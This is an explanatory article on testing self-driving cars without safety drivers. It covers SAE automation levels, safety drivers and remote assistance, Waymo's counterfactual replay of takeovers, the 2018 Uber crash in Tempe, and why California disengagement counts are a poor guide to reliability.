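# Testing Driverless Cars Without Safety Drivers: What It Does and Does Not Show About Reliability

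## What is driverless testing, and how does it differ from testing with a safety driver?

Driverless testing means testing a self-driving car on public roads with nobody on board who can take over the driving. It normally follows a longer period of supervised testing, in which a trained employee, the safety driver, sits at the wheel, watches the car drive and takes over when something looks wrong. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began testing without anyone at the wheel in Arizona in 2017. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, and the passenger-car companies May Mobility, Zoox and Nuro have since done the same.

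An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the car. This section uses the definitions of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides who may test such systems in the state, because they are precise. Under the DMV's April 2026 testing rules, *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7*, an ADS must be able to perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. The task consists of steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning maneuvers and signaling, but does not include choosing the destination.

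An ADS does not have to do all this everywhere. Its operating domain (the industry says "operational design domain") is the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. Waymo's first driverless area in Arizona covered around 160 square kilometers. Its first driverless permit in California covered streets and highways with limits of up to 65 mph, by day and night and in bad weather. Any claim about reliability holds only inside the domain, so good driving in a dry Phoenix suburb does not show that the system would drive well in other places or weather.

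### Who is driving

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels from 0, no automation, to 5, automation with no limits on place or conditions. The relevant difference here is between Level 2 and Level 4.

At Level 2 the car can center itself in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead at the same time, but this counts as driver assistance. The person is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals", in the words of the summary chart, SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At Level 4 nobody on board is driving, and the system will never require anyone to take over. (Level 3 sits awkwardly between: the system drives, but it may call the person back.)

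These levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the car, not how well the car drives. SAE International assigns a level by the role the designers intend for the human, not by what the human actually does, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. A Level 4 prototype that drives badly is still Level 4. The level can also determine whether a company needs a permit, since Seattle requires one for testing only from Level 3 upward. When residents noticed Tesla's Cybercabs on the city's streets in September 2026, its transportation department explained that the cars were running at Level 2 with a responsible person in the driver's seat, West Seattle Blog reported. Tesla therefore did not need a permit.

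A Level 4 test car with a safety driver is still a Level 4 car, not a Level 2 one, but the safety driver changes what happens when something goes wrong. If a sensor fails, or a road closure forces the car out of its operating domain, the car must either keep driving or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A safety driver can take over and do this, but in a driverless test the system has to do it alone.

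The safety driver's second job is to spot hazards the system misses, which is harder to hand over to the system. The system can respond to a failure it detects, but not to a pedestrian it has failed to detect. In a supervised test, the safety driver may see the pedestrian instead.

### The people behind a driverless car

Tests described as "driverless" usually still involve a person. Companies have several ways of keeping someone available to step in, and these differ a good deal in what that person can do and how soon.

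A safety driver can do all of the driving. The California DMV requires this person to sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of license and be able to take over "immediately". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rule lists what the driver has to watch: the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated driving system (ADS) handles the situation. In practice, "immediately" means within a human reaction time, provided the driver is paying attention.

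A safety monitor is an employee who sits somewhere other than the driver's seat and can typically stop the car but may not be able to steer it. The monitor can react as quickly as a safety driver, but stopping may be the only option, and a sudden stop is the wrong response in some places, such as a fast lane or a railroad crossing. Most of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still carried an employee in the front passenger seat in spring 2026, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), which called these employees "safety drivers" although they were safety monitors in the sense used here.

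When a test uses a following car, the employee rides close behind the test car instead of in it. They may be able to order a stop if they have a radio link, but otherwise they can only shield the test car from traffic once it has stopped, and walk up to it. California's definitions don't include this kind of escort. A test car with nobody in a seat with working controls needs a driverless permit there, even if an escort follows it.

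The remaining kinds of backup are remote. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and their replies are an unusually detailed public account.

Remote driving means that a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Six of the seven companies, all but Tesla, said that their remote staff do not do this. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, for example, that Aurora's trucks accept no steering, braking or accelerator commands from outside. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. It said that an operator can take control only when the car is stationary or nearly stationary, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph, for instance to move it out of an exposed position. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has a more limited tool, a prompt that makes a stopped car creep onto the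 shoulder at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

The low speeds make sense given the delay in the remote connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 3.4 meters at 25 mph and 1.3 meters at 10 mph.

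Remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice but the ADS still does the driving, is far more common. Motional, another robotaxi developer, described a typical case to Markey. A car encounters unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, stops, and sends the remote center a picture of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and proceeds only if it determines that the way is clear.

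Nobody continuously watches the road for the car. Waymo's remote agents answer requests from its cars but do not monitor them continuously. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Waymo gives the median one-way transmission delay as 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad, but an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to look and think. A car at 25 mph travels more than 30 meters in three seconds. Remote assistance can get a stuck car moving again, but it cannot stop a car from hitting a cyclist, and Waymo does not design it to.

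For that reason, the senator's concern about milliseconds applies more to remote driving than to advice. The greater worry with advice is that it could be wrong. All seven companies gave assurances that their systems would disregard unsafe suggestions, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. None of the seven would disclose how often its cars receive help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests means little because the car resolves the vast majority by itself before an agent answers. That may well be true, but without the figures nobody outside the company can check how much of a driverless car's good record is due to the people helping it.

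Philip Koopman, an engineer and persistent critic of the industry, goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026), arguing that all robotaxis have remote drivers. This stretches the term, because an agent who approves a lane change is not steering. But he is right that the safety of the car and its remote helpers should be judged together.

None of the seven companies operates at the far end of the scale, where there is no human backup at all. Even a car that can stop itself safely may then need a person to collect it. California uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for cases in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to wait for someone to retrieve it or drive it away. But a car whose only backup is remote assistance gets no human help in the second or two in which a collision develops.

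### Testing and commercial service

The California DMV defines testing as the operation of a vehicle on public roads by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate the vehicle's ADS. Members of the public may ride along if nobody pays for the trip. Charging fares counts as deployment, for which California has separate permits.

The line between testing and commercial service is clear in law but much less clear in engineering. By February 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than 400,000 paid rides and driving over four million miles a week, but their software was still changing. Waymo told Senator Markey that it checks with every software release that the cars refuse unsafe path suggestions. Each release somewhat changes the system that drives paying passengers, so the company must decide again how much of the evidence from the old version applies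 to the new one, a problem much like the one posed by the first driverless test.

Commercial status also doesn't show who is in the car. Tesla describes its Austin operation as a fully autonomous rideshare service, running since June 2025, yet for much of that time an employee sat up front in most of the cars. Judging reliability requires knowing who could have intervened, how fast, and which version of the software was driving. Whether the passenger paid is a regulatory matter. Commercial fleets, with their millions of miles, can therefore provide evidence about driverless operation that a small test program never could.

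### From Chandler to Palo Alto

According to Waymo (2017), the first trip on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat took place in 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode from a park to a doctor's office. Regular driverless tests began in October 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo had been running supervised tests since 2016. The company announced them on November 7. "This wasn't just a one-time ride or a demo," its chief executive, John Krafcik, told a conference in Lisbon, as reported by Korosec (2017) in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*. These early tests still had a safety monitor, because a Waymo employee rode in the second row, according to Mahoney (2017) in *Waymo begins autonomous testing without 'safety driver'*. Mahoney also reported doubts about the choice of Arizona, because the state did not require companies to disclose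 their crashes or the number of times a human took over.

California had required a driver in every test car until new rules took effect on April 2, 2018. In March, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel had struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and no company had applied for a driverless permit in the first days of the new rules, according to Sheehan (2018), in *Autonomous cars now allowed to test in California without safety drivers*. Waymo received the first permit at the end of October. The permit covered about three dozen cars in Santa Clara County, as Shepardson and Sage (2018) reported in *Waymo gets first California OK for driverless testing without backup driver*. The test area included Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Los Altos and Palo Alto, according to Quartz's *California gives Waymo the state’s first permit to test self-driving cars*.

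Eight years later, on November 24, 2026, the carmaker Lucid, the ride-hailing company Uber and Nuro, which writes the driving software, announced that they had begun driverless tests in the same four towns, after almost a year with safety drivers. They plan to open the service to the public in early 2027, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026). In Houston, where the companies also test, operators remain behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

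The Palo Alto cars may have run identical software on their last supervised drive and their first driverless one. The risk to a pedestrian at a crossing there still changed immediately, because the safety driver who might have braked for her was gone. That leaves the question of whether removing the driver also changes what the engineers know.

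## What can be learned while a safety driver is still in the car, and what does the driver hide?

A supervised test shows how the car drives until the safety driver intervenes. If the car covers 500 miles of city streets without a takeover, engineers can see how the system handled real traffic over that distance and what happened as a result. But if the driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody will ever know whether the car would have braked a moment later. Safety drivers rightly take over when they only suspect a problem, so engineers tend not to learn what the car would have done in the situations that matter most for safety.

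Supervised miles are still very useful for finding faults. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, argued in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that road tests are the more likely way to find problems that come up often, or that appear only when all the parts of the car work together. Takeovers also point engineers to particular weaknesses. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo replays each takeover on a computer and adds the situation to a library used to test later software. Estimating how many dangerous faults remain is much harder, but anyone deciding whether to take the driver out needs that estimate.

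### What the crash rate measures

A supervised car causes a crash when two things go wrong together: the ADS makes a dangerous mistake, and the safety driver fails to correct it. So, roughly,

crash rate with a safety driver ≈ rate of dangerous failures × share of them the driver misses.

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, or 100 per million miles, and its safety driver catches 99% of them. One mistake per million miles gets through and ends in a crash. If the engineers make such mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver has had little to do for weeks and now catches only 90%, one of the ten remaining mistakes per million miles still gets through, so the crash rate is unchanged.

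| | Early software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per million miles | 100 | 10 |
| Share the driver catches | 99% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles with a driver | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles without one | 100 | 10 |

These figures are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real. Someone who had only the supervised crash record would conclude that the software had not improved. Removing the driver would raise the crash rate a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second, and no one could tell from the record which case applied.

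The formula assumes that every dangerous failure would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and that drivers never cause a crash by taking over. It also leaves out crashes that neither the car nor the driver could prevent, such as a truck running into the back of the car at a red light. Adding ten of those per million miles to the example raises the supervised rate to 11 in both columns and the driverless rates to 110 and 20, so most of the supervised crashes would then reflect how other people drive.

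*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares the crash rates of fleets on San Francisco's city streets. Between December 2019 and November 2022, the supervised cars of four companies had 145 crashes in 9.2 million miles, or 15.7 per million, compared with 15.5 for Uber's ordinary human drivers. This pooled rate gave no sign of the gap that appeared between Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after the safety drivers left. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 58.6 on unpaid trips and 63.9 on paid ones.

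The gap can't all be attributed to crashes that Cruise's safety drivers had been preventing. Pooling four companies hides differences between them that would exist even if no driver ever intervened. The driverless samples were also small (14 crashes for Waymo, 27 and 17 for Cruise), and those cars drove more at night. The crash reports show how hard it is to separate the driver's contribution from the system's. The test car was standing still in half of the 145 supervised crashes. In 26 of the supervised crashes, somebody had switched the system off just before the impact. Chen and Shladover counted these against the system because they reasoned that its driving had led to the crash. They also point out that a takeover that prevents a crash produces no crash report.

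Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. They excluded every crash with a safety driver at the wheel because the contributions of the person and the automated driving system were "difficult to disambiguate".

If engineers knew which takeovers had prevented a crash, they could in principle add those to the crashes that did happen and calculate the driverless crash rate without removing the driver. Official disengagement counts can't be used for this because most takeovers don't prevent a crash. The industry instead uses counterfactual simulation, a computer replay that estimates what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

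### Replaying a takeover

Schwall and colleagues, all of them at Waymo, set out the procedure in enough detail to follow it step by step.

1. The car's log supplies its position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, together with what its sensors recorded.
2. Engineers feed these into a simulator that runs the driving software, and compute where the car would have gone. For the published results Waymo used the software version that was on the car that day. Newer software had already benefited from the lessons of these same takeovers, so using it could have misled readers.
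3. They compare the simulated path with the recorded movements of everyone else on the road. If the two never overlap, they count no contact.
4. If the paths do overlap, the engineers replace the recorded movements with a model of how a driver, cyclist or pedestrian responds to a sudden conflict. The simulated person takes some time to react and then brakes or swerves, within the limits of what people can do.
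5. If the car and the other party still meet, the engineers record a simulated contact. They estimate its severity from what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

Step 4 is needed because people react to one another. Suppose a test car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the car behind never has to brake. In the replay, the test car continues to slow, but the recorded car behind keeps its speed and drives through it. Without a model of how the driver behind would react, the simulator would report a collision that a real driver would almost certainly have avoided by braking.

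When Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver's takeover, more than 99.9% of cases involved no contact. The drivers may still have been right to take over, because they had to decide before they knew whether there would be contact.

### Waymo's 47 contacts

The results cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, plus 65,000 driverless miles there from January 2019 to September 2020. They come from old software in an older car, but they are still useful because Waymo published every contact, real and simulated, including even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

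| Expected harm | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury (class S0) | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no airbag (S1) | 1 | 8 |
| The same, with an airbag going off in any vehicle (S1) | 3 | 5 |
| More serious injury (S2 and S3) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts. The count of 18 leaves out two in which the safety driver took over and softened the impact, because the researchers recorded those under the worse, simulated outcome. By Waymo's estimate, takeovers prevented 27 of the 47 contacts (57%) and made two more milder, for a total of 29 (62%).

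Excluding one collision in driverless operation, the supervised cars had 19 real contacts, about 3.1 per million miles. In simulation, they would have had 46 without the takeovers, or 7.5 per million. By that estimate, removing the drivers would have multiplied contacts by about two and a half, far less than the hundredfold increase in the worked example. The main reason is that the formula leaves out crashes a safety driver can do little to prevent. In 14 of the 18 contacts in the "actual" column, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

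The takeovers also hid most angled collisions, in which one vehicle turns or drives across another's path. These appear once among the actual contacts and 14 times among the simulated ones. On comparable American roads, they account for 24% of fatal collisions, compared with 5% for rear-end crashes. Someone looking only at the actual contacts would have thought the cars' problem was being hit from behind at low speed.

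Four of the simulated angled collisions follow the same pattern. The Waymo was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, where a lane was splitting in two or two lanes had just merged. A car behind tried to squeeze past on the right, and the safety driver took over. In the simulation, without the takeover, the Waymo kept turning and the two cars collided. None of the four appears in the record of real crashes, but together they look like a weakness that an engineer could fix.

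Schwall and colleagues stress that another road user broke a rule or drove badly in nearly all 47 events, including the eight most severe. That fairly describes who made the mistake, but the contacts were not all unavoidable, since safety drivers avoided 27 of them. Safety drivers are a demanding standard, though. Waymo picks people with good driving records, trains them, and asks them only to watch, so the researchers expect them to avoid collisions better than someone who is busy driving.

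In 6.1 million miles, no test car left the road, rolled over or hit a fixed object, in reality or in simulation. Such crashes make up 27% of fatal crashes on comparable roads. Supervised testing gives good evidence about them because the result does not depend on whether a few takeovers were necessary.

By contrast, we can learn almost nothing from the driverless sample. The only contact occurred when another car ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing down, setting off the striking car's airbag. At the simulated rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, we would expect about half a contact in the sample's 65,000 miles. One contact is consistent with that rate, but also with a true rate several times lower or higher. Waymo also chose the end of the period so that it would include this collision. At its February 2026 pace, Waymo's driverless fleet covers 65,000 miles in under three hours.

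### The other people in the simulator

In the replays that produced the 29 simulated contacts, the software's behavior is fairly reliable, at least for the first moments, because the same program receives the data it received on the road. The weak point is the simulated behavior of other road users.

The one head-on collision in the data depends on an assumption about how the other driver would have behaved. Late at night, a vehicle came toward a Waymo in the wrong lane, and the safety driver took over. In the replay, the Waymo brakes to a complete stop and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed, with good reason, that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not swerve. If that driver had woken up in the last second and swerved, one of the eight most serious events would have been a near miss.

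Errors can also go the other way, because Waymo's published figures come from a model that gives one fixed response to each situation. Real drivers differ, and the same driver may be watching the road one moment and looking at a phone the next. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some replays without contact might have ended in a crash if the other person had been distracted. They suggest a more complicated method that assigns probabilities to a range of responses.

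The procedure has two further gaps. First, the engineers bring in the model only when the recorded paths overlap, so the replay can miss a collision in which another driver would have reacted to the Waymo by swerving into its way. Second, the sensor recordings come from the path the car actually took. Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) describes the same problem with running the software on logs from a human-driven car. Once the software would have steered differently, the recording no longer matches what the car would have detected, and realistic artificial sensor data is hard to produce. Replaying only a few seconds limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

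A simulation can miss a danger entirely if its driver model is poorly chosen. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) reports a simulation in which one car follows another and the front car brakes. In a pilot run, the following car used a standard driver model at its default settings and never hit anything, because that model keeps a very large gap. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive so that the gaps covered the range seen in real traffic, including short ones. A company that used the default drivers in its simulator could record no rear-end crashes, however abruptly its own cars braked. Waymo says it calibrated its models on real collisions and near-collisions, but the models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot test them.

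Burton holds that a company must check how faithful its simulator is before the results can count for much in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company can't do this for a single takeover, because it can observe only what happened after the driver took control. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies AI models that predict how a driving scene will unfold. It avoids the problem by running the whole test in a simulator, where researchers can repeat the same scene with a different action by the car and compare the model's prediction with the result. However, the other road users in the simulator follow fixed scripts, so the test leaves out the hardest part, which is how people would have reacted.

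A company can check its forecast of total contacts only after it removes the driver. It can use replayed takeovers to predict how many contacts a software version will have per million driverless miles, then run that version without drivers on the same roads and count the contacts. Kusano and colleagues describe driverless crash data as a way to confirm predictions made earlier in development, but they compare their own data, from 7.1 million driverless miles in three cities, with human drivers rather than with such a forecast. It would also be hard to compare the contact rate over those miles with the 7.5 contacts per million miles implied by the 2019 takeovers, because the software, the cities and the speed limits had all changed in between. If the two rates differed, it would be unclear whether the simulator had been wrong or the car had improved.

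Supervised testing can produce quite a detailed forecast of driverless safety, but testers need driverless miles to find out whether the forecast is accurate.

### How reliable is the safety driver?

The other unknown in the formula is the share of failures the driver misses. Templeton's essay says it might be one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and that developers should measure it on the road or in driving simulators. The range is so wide that the formula is useless without that measurement.

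The share also changes as the car improves. Philip Koopman argues that people supervise a system less reliably the more rarely it fails. If a car goes wrong every few minutes, the driver stays alert, and the main risks are a clumsy response and fatigue. If it almost never goes wrong, an inattentive driver does little harm. Koopman calls the dangerous range in between the "valley of degraded supervision", where failures are too rare to keep drivers attentive but still too common for public safety.

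In the worked example, a tenfold improvement in the software left the crash rate unchanged because the driver's catch rate fell from 99% to 90%. Had it fallen to 80%, the car with the better software would have crashed twice as often as the other. Koopman concludes that companies should supervise their safety drivers more strictly as the software matures, despite the temptation to supervise them less, at least until the software alone drives about as safely as a person.

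His curves are hypothetical and meant as an illustration, but the mechanism behind them has better support. Researchers have found the same lapse, which they call automation complacency, in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring. They have also found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. These findings don't establish an actual catch rate for safety drivers, and complacency may set in sooner or later depending on the route, the length of the shift and who else is in the car.

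Companies can change that last factor. Google's early test cars carried two people, one watching the road and one mainly watching the software. The second person could watch the road when the first briefly looked away, and Templeton's essay adds that a driver is unlikely to drift off completely next to a colleague. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are another safeguard.

The same essay proposes that developers judge the risk to the public by measuring the car and its safety drivers as a team. If the team does clearly better than an ordinary driver, the essay argues, the test puts people at no more risk than pizza delivery does. This standard seems reasonable for minor crashes but is hard to apply to deaths, because by the essay's own figures human drivers cause about one per 80 million miles, and most test programs never drive nearly that far. A developer therefore has to judge the team's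 fatal risk indirectly, from how well the drivers pay attention. Uber had the means to check its drivers' attention in Tempe, Arizona, but seldom used them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

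The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

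Even then it did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second in case the alarm was false, and to leave the response to the safety driver. They had also ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a crash. And they had switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake while the ADS was driving, because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the car had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

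The driver was watching her phone. It had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On an earlier lap, she had kept her eyes off this same stretch of road for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

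The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also strongly criticized the company. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one so it could run more cars, and had given the remaining driver a tablet for noting unusual events. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Those few checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year; Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had completed the route 73 times and received a performance award a few months earlier. The board also found that Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs.

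Uber's earlier crash record matters as much as that night for judging what supervised testing reveals. In the preceding year and a half, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and a passer-by had vandalized it in two. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other it hit a parked car after its operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Nothing in this record suggests that the cars could not cope with a person crossing the road. Yet Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it. Whenever a driver slowed down for such a person, the fault in the software did not show up in the crash record.

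Nobody would have sent this car out without a driver, and the one-second wait made some sense only because a human was supposed to use it. If engineers have designed the system to rely on the driver, a supervised test can understate what the software could do as well as overstate it. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency brake switched on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, also staged the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

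Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, put a second person back in each car, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Such measures make pedestrians safer, but they also make it harder to judge the software from the crash record. If a company's drivers go from catching 99% of software failures to catching 99.9%, crashes from those failures will fall by 90% even though the software hasn't changed.

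## What do disengagement counts measure?

Because a supervised car's crash record depends heavily on its driver, outsiders have often looked instead at how many times the driver had to step in. California collected this number for more than a decade. People usually express it as miles per disengagement and take a higher figure as a sign of better software, though the figure also depends on where a company drives, when it tells its drivers to take over, and which takeovers it reports.

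### What companies had to report

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode either because of a detected failure of the technology or because safe operation required the safety driver to take control immediately. Takeovers for other reasons, such as parking for lunch, did not have to be reported. In a driverless car, a disengagement meant switching the system off for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

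Every company with a testing permit, with or without safety drivers, had to file a report by January 1 for the twelve months ending on November 30. For each disengagement, the company stated:

- whether the car was capable of operating without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
- the type of road, such as a freeway, a street or a parking facility
- who or what started the disengagement: the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger
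- what had caused it, in language a non-technical person could follow

The company also listed how many miles each car had driven in automated mode each month, but it did not have to break those miles down by type of road. A reader could therefore count a company's disengagements on freeways but not calculate the number per freeway mile.

The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That was about twice the previous year's 4,498,066 miles. Test cars drove 3,945,171 of those miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

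These totals leave out commercial driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit. They also leave out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. By February 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were driving 9 million miles across all their cities in a little over two weeks, so even the full set of California reports covered a small part of the driving.

The California DMV did not announce an overall disengagement rate for the last year, and warned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, nevertheless compared Nuro's 157,561 test miles with Waymo's 3.3 million and Zoox's 1.2 million, and noted that Nuro's disengagements had risen from 103 to 244 in a year. The group concluded that the data gave little reason for confidence in the robotaxi Nuro is developing with Uber and Lucid.

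Nuro's figures average one disengagement every 646 miles. The rise from 103 disengagements to 244 does not by itself mean that the software got worse, since Nuro's rate would have improved if it had driven more than 2.4 times as far as the year before. Supervised tests of the Lucid car, the robotaxi meant to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, began at about the time the reporting year ended, so most of the 244 disengagements probably happened in other vehicles. The count also does not measure how many of them would have ended badly without a driver.

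### Why the rate is a poor guide to reliability

Three things multiply together to produce the number in a report:

reported disengagements per mile = difficult moments per mile × share in which the driver takes over × share the company reports.

Only the difficult moments have anything to do with the software, and they depend on the roads as well.

The share of disengagements a company reports depends on how it reads the rule. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, and a simulation later shows that the car would have stopped in time on its own. One company might report the takeover as necessary for safe operation because the driver could not have known the car would stop, while another might judge it unnecessary and leave it out.

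When the California DMV explained in 2026 why it was abolishing disengagement reports, it wrote that companies had been obliged to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The text of the reporting rule is narrower. A company that followed the text and one that followed the DMV's description could have filed very different numbers for the same driving.

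Waymo's Phoenix results give an idea of how different. The 29 simulated contacts in its 6.1 million supervised miles came from fewer than 0.1% of the takeovers it replayed, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers. Counting all of them gives a disengagement every 210 miles or less. Counting only the 29 gives one every 210,000 miles. (California's rule did not apply in Phoenix, so neither figure appeared in a report.)

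How often drivers take over in difficult moments depends on the company's instructions. Suppose two companies run identical software on identical roads for 100,000 miles each, and each has 1,000 difficult moments. If nobody stepped in, 900 would pass harmlessly, 90 would be close calls and 10 would end in a crash. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they take over all 1,000 times. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely.

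| Per 100,000 miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in harmless moments | 900 | 0 |
| Takeovers in close calls | 90 | 90 |
| Takeovers in would-be crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 100 | 1,000 |
| Crashes if nobody were at the wheel | 10 | 10 |

Company B looks ten times better, although both cars would crash equally often without a driver. If Company B's software were five times worse than Company A's, with 450 close calls and 50 would-be crashes, Company B would still report 200 miles per disengagement against Company A's 100.

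Company B's policy produces the better number but is more dangerous, because its drivers act later and have less time to brake or steer. If they are too late in even one of the ten would-be crashes, Company B will hit somebody whom Company A would have avoided. Real drivers can't sort harmless moments from close calls this neatly, but a company still has an incentive to tell its drivers to wait, because waiting can improve its rate.

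Roads can have as large an effect. If Company A moved its testing to a quiet suburb where difficult moments were a tenth as common, it would match Company B's rate without changing its software or its instructions. A company whose cars already drive well in the suburb has good reason to send them downtown, where it will learn more and report more disengagements.

These problems were central to an early dispute over the data. Waymo reported 63 disengagements in just over 350,000 California miles in 2017, about one every 5,600 miles. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance analyzed them by subcategory and argued that Waymo's cars were not yet as safe as human drivers and were improving more slowly than enthusiasts claimed. He said companies should test on private tracks until they could prove otherwise. Two think-tank analysts, Caleb Watney and Marc Scribner, replied in Techdirt's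 *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* that companies used different definitions, strategies and roads, and that a safety driver lets a company test in places its car cannot yet handle. They also objected that Marchand's subcategories held fewer than 20 events each, which they called several orders of magnitude too few.

That last objection is overstated. If a company records 20 events, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31. That range is too wide to show a modest improvement, but a fall from 20 to 5 over the same mileage would be hard to explain by chance. For the full 63 disengagements, the range is about 48 to 81. The other objections are stronger, because more miles would narrow the statistical range but would not correct for a takeover policy that can change the result tenfold.

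### When a trend can be informative

The best argument for counting disengagements is that a company can compare its own counts over time while holding everything except the software steady. Suppose Company A drives the same loop at the same hours for a year, gives its safety drivers the same instructions throughout, and reports every takeover. If its disengagements fall from 1,000 to 500 over the same distance, the software has probably improved. The absolute number still means little, but interpreting the drop doesn't require a comparison with Company B.

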